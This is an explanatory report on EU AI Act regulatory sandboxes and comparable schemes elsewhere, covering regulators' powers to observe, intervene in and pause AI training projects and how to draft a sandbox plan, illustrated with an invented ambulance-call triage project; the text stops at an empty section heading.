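# Regulators observing live AI research projects under a sandbox agreement: access, communication, intervention and pausing

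## What a sandbox agreement is and who takes part in it

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework in which an organisation develops or tests an innovative product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In artificial intelligence (AI), it lets a public authority follow a system before anyone can buy or use it, sometimes while the developer is still training the underlying model. The authority and the developer settle a sandbox agreement in advance. It consists of a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's aims, activities, timetable and safeguards, and terms and conditions of participation, which cover matters such as liability, intellectual property, confidential information and fees.

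Participation is voluntary, so through a sandbox a regulator sees only the work of developers who apply to join. Developers hope to find out early how the law applies to their products and to reach the market sooner. The regulator wants to learn how the technology behaves before having to write or enforce rules about it.

### An idea from software and finance

The word "sandbox" comes from programming, where it means a closed-off environment for running untested code so that a fault cannot damage the rest of the system. Financial regulators borrowed the idea, as the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) recounts, and the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the country's financial firms, was the first to set up a formal scheme, for products such as digital payments and cryptocurrencies. Accounts differ on whether the scheme began in 2015 or 2016, because the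 FCA set it out in 2015 and admitted the first firms in 2016. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives 2016 and lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the fields that later copied it. Supporters still cite the FCA's scheme because its participants raised more capital than comparable firms. Critics, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, reply that a sandbox can make a firm seem officially approved without dealing with wider risks.

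When sandboxes were extended to AI, regulators became involved at an earlier stage of a project. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox generally as a supervised space where companies test products in real-world conditions before sale. Marcelin quotes the wider definition in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which lets providers "develop, train, validate and test" a system under supervision, with real-world conditions only "where appropriate". A project can therefore enter an AI sandbox when it consists of a dataset and a plan for a training run, before there is a product to test.

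### The parties

The competent authority is the public body that the law puts in charge of the sandbox. Each EU member state designates its own. Two EU-level bodies may also run sandboxes: the European Data Protection Supervisor, for the EU's own institutions, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act. The AI Office's remit comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The remit covers, with exceptions, AI systems whose provider (or a company in the same group) also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Small and mid-sized firms get priority access, although the remit also includes the largest developers' own chatbots.

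The participant is the company, public body or research group whose project is in the sandbox. Authorities usually select participants from applicants and admit them in groups. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, a survey by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives a typical group size of four to twenty organisations and a duration of three months to two years. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, picked six projects from more than fifteen applications for a recent round on services for elderly people.

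The Commission adopted common rules for all sandboxes under the AI Act on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU legislation, reproduces their preamble. Authorities should make the terms clear as early as possible, and participants should agree to them before entering; an electronic signature is enough. Small firms and public bodies should take part free unless exceptional costs arise, and authorities may charge others the actual cost of the service. When choosing participants, authorities consider how much legal uncertainty a project raises, how novel it is and how much they are likely to learn from it. They may also weigh the maturity of the proposal against their own capacity, so an understaffed authority could reasonably turn away a project at an early stage of research.

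A data protection authority joins when the project uses personal data, as the training of AI models often does. Under the European Union's Omnibus law, the competent authority must involve it in supervising that part of the work, and must likewise involve any other regulator whose field the project touches. A hospital tool that reads scans could thus have one supervisor for the AI Act, another for patients' data and a third for medical devices, each with its own powers. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a simulation of this kind of cooperation. The agency, which regulates Germany's telecommunications and energy networks, began it in May 2025 with the Hessian digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner. The partners worked through two cases of medical AI and published their final report in March 2026.

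Outside testers supply skills that the authority lacks. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025), a proposal for organising technical assessment in AI sandboxes, describes the work as a collaboration with both competent authorities and technical experts. The preamble in Europalov lists publicly supported testing facilities, research laboratories and notified bodies (the organisations that certify products against EU rules) among the possible helpers. A notified body that helps to shape a system in the sandbox may later have to assess it, and the Commission's condition is that the earlier involvement must not compromise that assessment.

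Whoever follows the project on the authority's behalf, official or outside expert, is an observer.

### The stages of building a model

Most of what observers can learn depends on when they arrive. Projects differ, and developers go back and forth between stages, but the work generally runs in this order.

| Stage | What the developer does | What an observer can usefully watch |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Gathers, licenses, cleans and filters text, images or records | Where the data come from, whether they include personal data, what the filters take out |
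| Training | Adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that reduce its errors on the data | Test results on saved copies of the model, changes to the plan, unexplained jumps in ability |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on smaller, chosen sets of examples or on ratings of the model's answers, to suit it to a task and shape its conduct | The examples and ratings, and the model's behaviour before and after |
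| Evaluation | Measures ability, errors, bias and dangerous behaviour on tasks that were absent from the training data | Who chose the tests, which ones the model failed, what the developer did next |
| Real-world testing | Tries the system on real people or in real operations before release | Consent, incidents, complaints, and how often staff override the system |

A training run continuously adjusts a model's parameters on data, and for a large model it can last weeks or months. During the run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model at that moment. Developers do this largely because they would otherwise lose all the work so far if the hardware failed. To resume a run properly, they need to save the parameters, the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts them, and the point the run has reached in the data. Testing the model requires only the parameters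 and the software that runs them.

Outsiders would have little reason to follow training without checkpoints. During the run itself, they mostly see a curve of the model's average error, which shows whether training is going smoothly but gives little idea of which abilities the model has acquired. To find that out, someone has to test a checkpoint on tasks. A checkpoint from before fine-tuning often follows instructions badly, so a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the testers have not yet found a way to get the model to do it.

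Observation is most useful where mistakes are hard to undo, which makes the data stage especially important. If a model has trained on medical records that the developer had no right to use, deleting the records does not remove what the model learned from them, and the dependable remedy may be to retrain it from an earlier point. An observer who misses the first round of tests during evaluation can usually ask for another. Marcelin reports a related argument by Claudio Novelli and colleagues that sandboxes should offer different tracks, because a system in early development needs different support from one that is nearly finished.

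Existing schemes tend to admit projects late in development. Some authorities look for technological maturity when they select projects, and the AI sandbox that Dubai opened in October 2026 accepts only products that have reached at least a first usable version, according to *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026) by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The AI Act allows regulators to supervise a model during training, but they have so far had little occasion to do so.

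### Relief, guidance and private contracts

People use "sandbox" for schemes that offer participants quite different things, and sometimes confuse them with private testing.

Some sandboxes relax the rules. Utah passed an AI law in 2024 that created an office that can grant companies up to two years of "regulatory mitigation" while they run a pilot. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this can mean an exemption from state rules, a cap on fines, or time to fix a breach. Dubai's scheme may also explore exemptions, subject to approval by the relevant authorities. An authority can only grant relief within its own powers, so a company with a waiver in Utah is still subject to Californian and federal law. The relief also gives the regulator leverage over the project, because a participant that breaks the conditions could lose it.

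Other sandboxes leave the rules in place and help the participant to meet them. The CNIL did this with France Travail, the French public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. People might type far more about themselves into the tool than it needed, so the CNIL recommended standard prompts that steer users towards entering as little personal data as possible, and filters that block sensitive terms. The project gave France Travail early guidance on the law and the CNIL a worked example of how a privacy principle applies to a system whose output nobody can fully predict.

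The EU's AI sandboxes are mainly of this second, advisory kind, though they offer some relief. According to The Regulatory Review, participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for damage to third parties. Completing a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the system.

An embedded assessor, meaning an independent evaluator whom an AI company hires by contract and gives working access, is in a different position from a regulator. Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku* reports that the Czech Standardization Agency drew a similar distinction in a survey of organisations that might use a future Czech sandbox. The agency contrasted the regulator, who must keep its institutional role even while helping, with a legal adviser, who works only in the client's interest. It also treated the technical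 testbed, a facility for measuring things like accuracy, bias and security, as separate, because its results don't include an official interpretation of the law unless a competent regulator takes part. An embedded assessor falls somewhere between regulator and adviser. The assessor is supposed to judge the company rather than serve it, but has no public powers and depends on the contract for presence in the company, access and the right to publish.

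A single sandbox can mix these categories. A state agency and its non-profit subsidiary oversee Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, where model developers and third-party testers work out common evaluation methods. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask whom an outsider in their project's meetings reports to, since an official may be able to act on something a contractor could only record.

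### How many sandboxes exist

The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide in January 2025. Of these, 59 were national, and 31 of the national ones focused on AI. The count included sandboxes that governments had only announced and some that had already finished, so fewer were running. More have followed, including Dubai's and one that Singapore announced in July 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The UK's medicines regulator was expanding its AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, in the autumn of 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter, *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few dozen AI sandboxes, including planned and finished ones.

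The European figures are clearer and much lower. According to a tally by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites, only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025, with 12 systems from the AI Act's high-risk category. Five other states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced nothing. In May 2026 The Regulatory Review still counted only one in operation across the 27 states. Germany had run its simulation but no real sandbox, and in September the Czech agency was still asking organisations what they would want from one.

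The AI Act originally required every member state to have a national sandbox working by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus law, which Parliament and Council adopted that July, moved the date to 2 August 2027. According to the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a state can meet the obligation jointly with others or by joining an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent national coverage. The Commission caused part of the delay, because its common rules came only in November 2026 and national authorities had to design and staff their schemes without them. The authorities now have less than nine months to apply those rules. Uneven preparation is also a risk because, as Marcelin points out, developers may shop around for the most lenient authority if some are better resourced or stricter than others.

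On 4 December 2026 the member states also agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general. It is not binding, and the Commission proposed it for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, so the AI Act still governs AI sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that the recommendation calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

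When a sandbox agreement covers a model still in training, the parties need to decide what the observers see, how observers and researchers communicate, when the authority may intervene, and whether it can stop the work.

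## Which law applies and what powers it gives the regulator

Before signing a sandbox agreement, a developer should find out what the authority could do without one. Those powers depend mostly on the stage of the project. The same regulator may be able to order a product off the market but have no say over how the company trains the product's successor. In the EU, a sandbox extends some oversight to development, because the participant accepts supervision that the AI Act would otherwise impose only at release.

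### What the AI Act leaves alone

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions that cover most research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university group that builds and uses a model only to study how language models store facts therefore stays outside the Act permanently. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, including commercial work, until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

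Under the Act, a company can therefore train a model to screen job applicants, a high-risk use, without telling any authority. The Act sets standards for the training data of high-risk systems, but the company only has to meet them when it releases the product, after training is over. The Omnibus law of July 2026 changed several paragraphs of Article 2 but not these two.

The temporary exemption can end before a developer sells anything. "Putting into service" includes a company's first use of its own system for its intended purpose, so a laboratory that gives an unreleased model to its staff for everyday work may have lost the exemption. Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing, and it requires developers to follow other EU law while the exemption lasts.

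Data protection law matters most here. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority can demand information, gain access to premises under national procedural rules, and ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Training on personal data counts as processing, so a ban can halt a training run whether or not the project is in a sandbox. The data protection official who joins a sandbox as the competent authority's partner may therefore have stronger powers over training than the competent authority does.

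According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can serve many different tasks) have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, or once it is clear that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can fall due before the run ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of the large pre-training run, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption that lasts until release. Even on the Commission's reading, officials learn from the notice that a run exists, but the notice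 does not let them observe it.

### What entry into a sandbox adds

Article 57 is the main provision. Its opening paragraphs cover who must set up sandboxes and with what resources. Paragraph 5 defines the sandbox, and paragraphs 6 to 8 provide for guidance, supervision, written proof of what the participant did, and an exit report. The later paragraphs cover other regulators' involvement, the authority's powers, liability, and reporting to the EU level. Marcelin notes that the Commission must also build a single online interface with information on all the sandboxes. This should eventually make it easier to compare terms before applying.

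Paragraph 11 sets out the powers. The authority keeps its existing supervisory and corrective powers. Participants must adequately mitigate any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development and testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or participation in the sandbox.

The word "development" in that paragraph brings a training run within the authority's powers. Outside a sandbox, Article 2(8) would exempt the run from those powers, but the Act's preamble confirms that this exemption does not displace the sandbox rules. A company that applies to a sandbox therefore gives the authority a power to intervene in its research that the authority could not have claimed on its own initiative. Companies should weigh this against the benefits, and authorities should explain it to applicants, many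 of whom will think of a sandbox mainly as free legal advice.

The power applies to the testing process and to participation in the sandbox. Article 57 does not mention ordering a company to delete a model or to stop training it elsewhere. A company that the authority removes from the sandbox is back under the ordinary rules, and Article 2(8) lets it continue the same run unless another law forbids this. An authority that wants a pause to last after a participant leaves has to get the participant to promise this in the agreement.

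Paragraph 11 also requires authorities to act "within the limits of the relevant law", so much depends on national legislation. The statute that designates the authority sets out whether officials may enter a server room or question a researcher. Some member states may not have such a statute yet. The preamble to the Commission's common rules, which Europalov reproduces, encourages pilot projects before member states have formally designated their authorities. A body that has not been designated cannot use the AI Act's powers, so in a pilot its authority over the project comes from the contract and from any other law it enforces.

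Article 59 also allows sandbox participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if their system serves a substantial public interest in a field such as health, energy, transport or public administration. They must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when participation ends or the retention period runs out. For a hospital with years of patient records, this permission could be a stronger reason to apply than the regulator's advice.

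Article 58 requires the Commission to adopt common principles for how sandboxes operate, including on eligibility and selection. The old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* shows that the Omnibus added governance, which covers the role of data protection authorities and coordination between national and EU level. Under Article 58, authorities must also answer an application within three months, and the length of participation must suit the project's complexity and scale, with extension possible.

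### Testing on real people

The authority has powers over tests outside the laboratory whether or not they are part of a sandbox. Article 60 lets developers of high-risk systems run real-world tests outside a sandbox, under a plan that the market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) must approve. Where national law allows it, 30 days of silence counts as approval. Testing may last six months, and the developer can extend it by six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Member states must empower the authority to demand information and to inspect the tests unannounced, remotely or on site. Under Article 76, it can also suspend or end them.

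This framework has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. When the test takes place inside a sandbox, the authority agrees the safeguards with the participant and can relax some of the conditions, including the six-month limit. The testing plan becomes part of the sandbox plan, so the participant does not have to draw up two documents. A sandbox therefore gives the regulator few new powers over a company already heading for a field trial, whereas nearly all its sandbox powers over a company in the middle of training are new.

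The rules for real-world tests depend on where the Act lists the product. The European Union's Omnibus law extended Article 60, which already covered the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety regimes, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests. A state that permits them must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require a testing plan agreed with the authority. The framework must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but it need not require that someone be able to reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because some actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

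Section B products also have limited access to the sandboxes, because Articles 57 to 59 apply to them only insofar as their sectoral law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to write those requirements into the machinery rules. The maker of an AI safety component for an industrial robot may therefore have to wait until then for an AI Act sandbox, although the same firm's other AI projects could enter one next year.

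### The AI Office's sandbox and its inspectors

Under Article 57(3a), the AI Office "may establish" its own sandbox (wording from ai-act-law.eu), so unlike the member states it has no deadline and could decide not to. If it does establish one, the sandbox rules apply "where relevant" with the AI Office in place of the national authority, which should include the power to suspend.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office investigative powers, in Article 75a, which do not depend on a sandbox. Its officials may:

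- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine and copy books, data and other records on any medium
- ask staff for explanations on the subject of the inspection and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires
- order access to an AI system, with explanations, and order the company to keep relevant data

A company may decline an informal request for information, but anything it does supply must be correct. It must answer a request made by formal decision, and if it refuses, the AI Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day. Where national law requires a court to authorise an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. If a company obstructs the inspectors, national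 authorities must help them and can call in the police.

These powers exist to enforce the AI Act's obligations, few of which apply to a model still in training. The AI Office can inspect a company about a chatbot already on sale, and the records it collects could touch on the chatbot's successor. Its legal basis would be weaker for an inspection solely of an unreleased model. It can seal premises to secure evidence, but not to stop a training run. Its right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so it cannot use that right to enter an American developer's data centre in Texas, although it can still demand documents and inspect remotely.

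Article 75b provides an option between inspection and voluntary supervision. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, and a breach can then lead to a fine. Article 57 does not make the promises in a sandbox plan binding in this way, although a participant that breaks them may lose its place or its protection from fines.

### The Commission's common rules

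Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026 contains the detailed rules that Article 58 calls for. It is binding and applies in every member state without national legislation. Because it ranks below the AI Act, it can specify how authorities use their Article 57 powers but cannot give them new ones. In its comments on the draft (EDPS (2026)), the European Data Protection Supervisor identified Article 58(1) as the legal basis and noted that the rules extend to all sandboxes under Article 57. The rules therefore bind the AI Office and the EDPS as well as, for example, a regional authority in Spain.

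The Official Journal published the regulation on 11 November 2026. Under the EU treaties, it enters into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 December 2026, unless it sets another date. The member states' deadline of 2 August 2027 is still the date with practical consequences.

The preamble states that authorities should use common templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, and depart from them only where a project strictly requires it. It also states that rejected applicants should be able to appeal, with the right to be heard, see the file and receive reasons. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business news report on the adopted rules, reports that companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union who takes responsibility in writing for their compliance. It also reports that authorities will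 have to order a suspension in the most serious cases, whereas the Act only gives them the power to do so.

A company that goes through a sandbox in one country will want the results to count in another. FARI's *From Blueprint to Reality* (June 2025), a Brussels AI institute's study of how to put the sandboxes into practice, raised doubts about how far one authority's position could bind others. Under the Commission's compromise, the rules aim at mutual recognition of results, and market surveillance authorities and certifiers should "positively take into account" the exit report. But leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act, so the participant gains useful evidence that another authority can still disagree with.

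The AI Act's preamble leaves sandboxes under other legislation unaffected, so the CNIL's programme for privacy questions continues under data protection law. The Brussels Times reports that sandboxes under the member states' recommendation of 4 December can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko saw the Commission's proposal for that recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Applicants should check their scheme's legal basis, since a national sandbox outside the AI Act may offer exemptions that an AI Act sandbox cannot.

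### Whether training a general-purpose model can enter

The sandbox rules are written for AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when the developer adds further components, such as a user interface. This matters because the most consequential training runs produce models, and their developers may not decide until later what products to build on them.

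Several provisions suggest that a model on its own cannot enter a sandbox. Article 57 refers to "innovative AI systems" throughout. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, the draft rules required applicants to have an AI system that was not yet on the market or that they were substantially modifying, and newmoney describes the same condition in the adopted version. The AI Office's own sandbox is also for systems. In addition, only the Commission supervises the obligations on general-purpose models, so a national authority that admitted one could not give an authoritative opinion on whether it met them.

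Other wording favours admitting training projects to a sandbox. The European Commission's draft of December 2025 and the final preamble both list training among the activities a sandbox is meant to enable. The final text opens applications to "any provider or prospective provider within the scope" of the AI Act, and the Act defines "provider" to include companies that develop general-purpose models. The final text also lets a project qualify as innovative through novel methods or architectures at any stage of a system's life cycle, which would include a new way of training.

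The most defensible reading is that a training run can enter the sandbox as a step in building a particular system. This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the Act recognises "general-purpose AI systems", which include chatbots without any specialised function. A developer could apply with the next version of its chatbot and bring the training of the underlying model under supervision as well. A laboratory that trains a model only to study its capabilities, with no system planned, has no system to apply with. Groups that rely on Article 2(6) face a further difficulty, because the system they are building will never fall within the Act's scope.

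The sandbox then depends on who developed the model and the system. If a company builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model it trained itself, the AI Office normally supervises it. If a hospital supplier fine-tunes another company's model to summarise patient notes, the national authority supervises it. A medical device stays with the national authority even when its maker also trained the underlying general-purpose model, because the AI Office's remit excludes products covered by Annex I. Biometric systems are not excluded, so they go to the AI Office if the model and system come from the same group.

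### How other jurisdictions compare

Outside the EU, few sandboxes are based on an AI statute. Regulators there rely on sector-specific laws, waivers or contracts.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Does it waive rules? | Can the authority stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | National authorities, the EDPS or the AI Office | Mostly no; protection from fines and some reuse of personal data | By law, for testing and participation |
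| UK: AI Live Testing | Financial Conduct Authority | No general waiver | By law over the financial firms it authorises; by agreement over others |
| UK: AI Airlock | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | No | By law for trials on patients and devices on sale; by agreement for simulations |
| UK: AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Government or individual regulators | Yes, for a limited time | Would depend on the legislation |
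| US: SANDBOX Act (bill) | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with federal agencies | Yes, federal rules | By ending the waiver |
| US: Utah | State Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Yes, by individual agreement | By ending the agreement |
| US: Texas | State Department of Information Resources | Yes, state rules, for up to 36 months | By removing the participant |
| US: executive order of June 2026 | Federal government | No | No; developers join the pre-release review voluntarily |
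| South Korea: ICT regulatory sandbox | Ministry of Science and ICT | Yes, for up to two years, renewable once | By law, through withdrawal of the special permission |

The British schemes rely on powers the regulators already had. Under financial services legislation, the FCA can impose requirements on an individual bank or insurer, including one in AI Live Testing, its programme for firms that are ready to try AI with customers. Those powers do not automatically cover a technology company that trains a bank's model, so the FCA would influence the training through the bank's contract with that company.

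Medical AI follows a similar pattern. A manufacturer must notify the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, before testing an uncertified device on patients in a clinical investigation, and the MHRA can object. A simulation on past records in the AI Airlock has no such step. The MHRA's legal position may become stronger. Arnold & Porter report that the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of an expert commission on AI in health care, including staged authorisation, and that the health bill contains a power to create a licensing regime in which the MHRA could assess devices itself. Staged authorisation could give the regulator a formal decision to make at several points in a product's life, although later regulations will have to set the details.

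The UK's proposed AI Growth Lab, which the government put out for consultation in October 2025, would let supervised projects operate with particular rules switched off or modified. The US SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let a company apply for a two-year waiver of federal regulations and renew it for up to ten years in total. Texas's programme, set up under a state law in force since January 2026, protects participants from prosecution under the rules it has waived, but does not waive the law's core prohibitions on harmful uses of AI.

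Waivers give a regulator little influence over training. Withdrawing a waiver restores a rule, which stops the project only if the project would break that rule. Most of the rules that companies want waived, such as licensing requirements for health services, concern products in use, and a training run rarely breaks them. Utah could end a pilot of an AI therapist by cancelling the agreement, but the company could keep training the underlying model.

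The regulator's leverage extends to training when the sandbox permission covers the training itself, as in South Korea. The country's data protection commission has used the sandbox to let developers of self-driving vehicles and delivery robots train on original street video, without blurring faces, under conditions on security and use. Ordinary privacy law would require them to anonymise the footage, which makes it harder for a model to learn where a pedestrian is looking. Withdrawing the permission would oblige the developer to stop using the footage.

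## Drafting the sandbox plan

Once the legal basis is clear, the developer and the authority have to agree on a plan for what will happen inside the sandbox. In the EU, the AI Act protects participants from fines only if they "observe the specific plan", in the wording reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, and follow the terms of participation and the authority's guidance. A participant with a vague plan may be unable to show that it kept to it.

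Too much detail is also risky. Under the Commission's draft rules, an authority may suspend a project if the participant breaches the conditions in the plan, so a participant who needlessly promises to finish every test by noon commits a breach whenever a test runs late. Drafters can avoid this by marking which entries are commitments and which are estimates.

This list of contents comes from Article 5 of the draft *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), which the European Commission published for comment in December 2025. The regulation it adopted in November 2026 differs in places. For example, the adopted preamble in Europalov extends free participation to public bodies, which the draft did not mention. Anyone writing a plan should check each item, time limit and fee rule against the adopted articles.

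### An invented project

As a hypothetical example, a company with 40 employees wants to sell ambulance services a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency. It fine-tunes another developer's published language model on transcripts of past calls. The training run has ten one-week stages, and the company saves a checkpoint at the end of each.

The company rents 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models, at €2.50 an hour each. That costs €3,840 a day (64 × 24 × €2.50), or €26,880 a week, even when the chips are idle. The sandbox lasts 26 weeks. The AI Act classes systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, and a national authority supervises the project because the company did not build the underlying model.

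### The seven items in the draft

The plan starts with information about the applicant and the AI system. "An AI-based assistant for emergency services" would meet that requirement and fit almost anything. If the company replaced the underlying model in week 8, or began to rank fire calls as well, nobody could tell whether the project was still within the plan. A usable entry names the changes that would make it a different system:

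> The system ranks waiting ambulance calls and puts each in one of four urgency classes. A dispatcher decides which ambulance goes where. The company and the regulator must agree on a change to this plan before the company replaces the underlying model, adds a source of data or lets the system send ambulances.

For the timetable, the draft requires only an estimate, with an end date. Besides the project's complexity, the length depends on the authority's capacity and on how much of the conformity assessment (the check a high-risk system must pass before sale) the sandbox will cover. With "about six months from the new year", the authority cannot reserve staff for the weeks when checkpoints arrive, and neither side can work out the last day for agreeing an extension. The invented plan fixes the outer dates and leaves some room between them:

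> The project starts on Monday 10 January 2028 and ends on Friday 7 July 2028. Training takes place in weeks 5 to 14. The company may start a stage up to three working days late if it tells the authority the day before.

Objectives are harder to write because a company's own objective is usually to make a product. The draft requires the authority to evaluate the project against the plan's objectives at the end, but "to develop a safe and trustworthy triage tool" gives it nothing to measure. An objective works better as a question with a number in it. In the invented project, the ambulance services supply two test sets of 6,000 past calls. Each set includes 600 calls where the crew found a life-threatening emergency, and dispatchers had put 546 of them (91%) in the top urgency class.

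> The project will test whether the system can put at least 570 of 600 life-threatening calls (95%) in the top class while putting no more than 1,500 of all 6,000 calls there. The project is complete when the company has run this test, whatever the result.

Without the limit of 1,500, a system that put every call in the top class would pass despite being useless. The last sentence separates completing the project from succeeding, so that the company has less reason to hide a poor score.

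The plan must also describe the legal requirements it covers. Wording as broad as "all applicable law" leaves the authority free to advise on whatever it finds easiest, and under the draft participants stay responsible for any law that the sandbox does not supervise. Legal 500 reports that the obligations for high-risk systems of this type apply from 2 December 2027, so the invented company's tool will have to meet them at launch. Software that sorts patients by urgency may also count as a medical device, which would bring in another regulator and possibly a certification body.

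> The authority will advise on Articles 10 (data), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy) of the AI Act. By the end of week 4 it will also give its view, with the medical devices regulator, on whether the system is a medical device. The company remains responsible for complying with all other law.

The draft requires the company to state whether the system processes personal data and whether the data protection authority needs to take part. Two yes-or-no answers would meet this requirement. If the authority then found at the end of week 9 that the company had no right to use the transcripts, the company would already have spent €134,400 on chips for five stages of training. Removing callers' names does not solve the problem, because an address or a description of an accident can identify a patient. The plan should also specify what happens to the model when the company deletes the data.

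> The company trains on 2 million transcripts from two ambulance services and treats them as health data. Training starts only after the data protection authority has confirmed the legal basis in writing. The company deletes the transcripts in week 26. The company may keep the model if tests agreed with the data protection authority recover no caller's details from it.

The sixth item covers risk safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, but only where the parties consider them "necessary and appropriate", so a plan could omit them. The usual promise to report serious incidents promptly would also achieve little during training. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Most of what can go wrong in the first 18 weeks of the invented project, before the system meets a live call, would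 fall short of that. The plan therefore needs its own list of events:

> The company telephones the authority within four hours and writes to it within 24 hours if call data leave the isolated environment, the model reproduces a caller's details, or anyone uses a checkpoint outside the project.

This duty is in addition to the GDPR's, which generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a data breach. Test scores that require someone to act belong in a separate list of triggers.

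If the project includes real-world testing, the testing plan is the last item. "A pilot with a partner ambulance service" leaves open who will see the rankings and whether anyone will act on them. The invented company chooses a silent trial, in which the system runs beside the dispatchers without influencing them:

> In weeks 19 to 24, the system ranks live calls in one control room, but dispatchers do not see the rankings. After each shift, the ambulance service's medical director compares the rankings with what the crews found.

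Real-world tests normally require consent, but the company cannot ask a caller who is reporting a cardiac arrest to read an information sheet. Before week 19, the parties need to settle whether callers count as taking part in a silent trial and, if they do, whether the law lets the authority accept another safeguard, such as a public notice and a way to object afterwards. If callers do count and the law does not allow another safeguard, the company has to test on recordings.

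### Selection and fees

The draft repeats the AI Act's three-month limit for answering applicants but does not specify when the three months begin. Under the Act they run from the application, but an authority that admits projects in groups might prefer to count from the closing date, so applicants should ask. The parties then agree the plan "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline. If the invented company applies on 1 September 2027, it should have its answer by 1 December, leaving just under six weeks to settle the plan before 10 January. It should not commit to renting the chips until both sides have signed.

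The applicant can write much of the plan before then. Authorities judge applications partly on why the project needs a sandbox and how it serves the public interest, so a good application already contains the objectives and the legal questions. The draft allows a developer to apply together with the organisation that will use the system. The invented company would do well to apply with the ambulance services, because they hold the transcripts and run the control room.

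As a small firm, the company pays no fee, but the authority may recover exceptional costs. The European Commission's draft defines these as costs beyond what the authority "can reasonably expect from the sandbox plan", so what counts as exceptional depends on the plan. If the plan provides for an outside laboratory to test every checkpoint, the authority should have budgeted for it. If the plan doesn't mention a laboratory and the authority hires one in week 10, it may bill the company. The authority must warn applicants before participation starts that it may charge these costs, and it must itemise the invoice.

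The draft requires authorities to publish a list of fees while applications are open, so larger companies can check theirs in advance. Under the adopted rules, newmoney reports, companies from outside the EU must pay towards administrative, technical and supervisory costs. The draft makes no exception for small non-EU companies.

These rules cover the authority's costs, but not who pays for computing when an observer wants an extra test. Each week, the invented plan sets aside 200 accelerator-hours for such requests, which costs the company €500 and uses less than 2% of its rented capacity.

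### Changes and extensions

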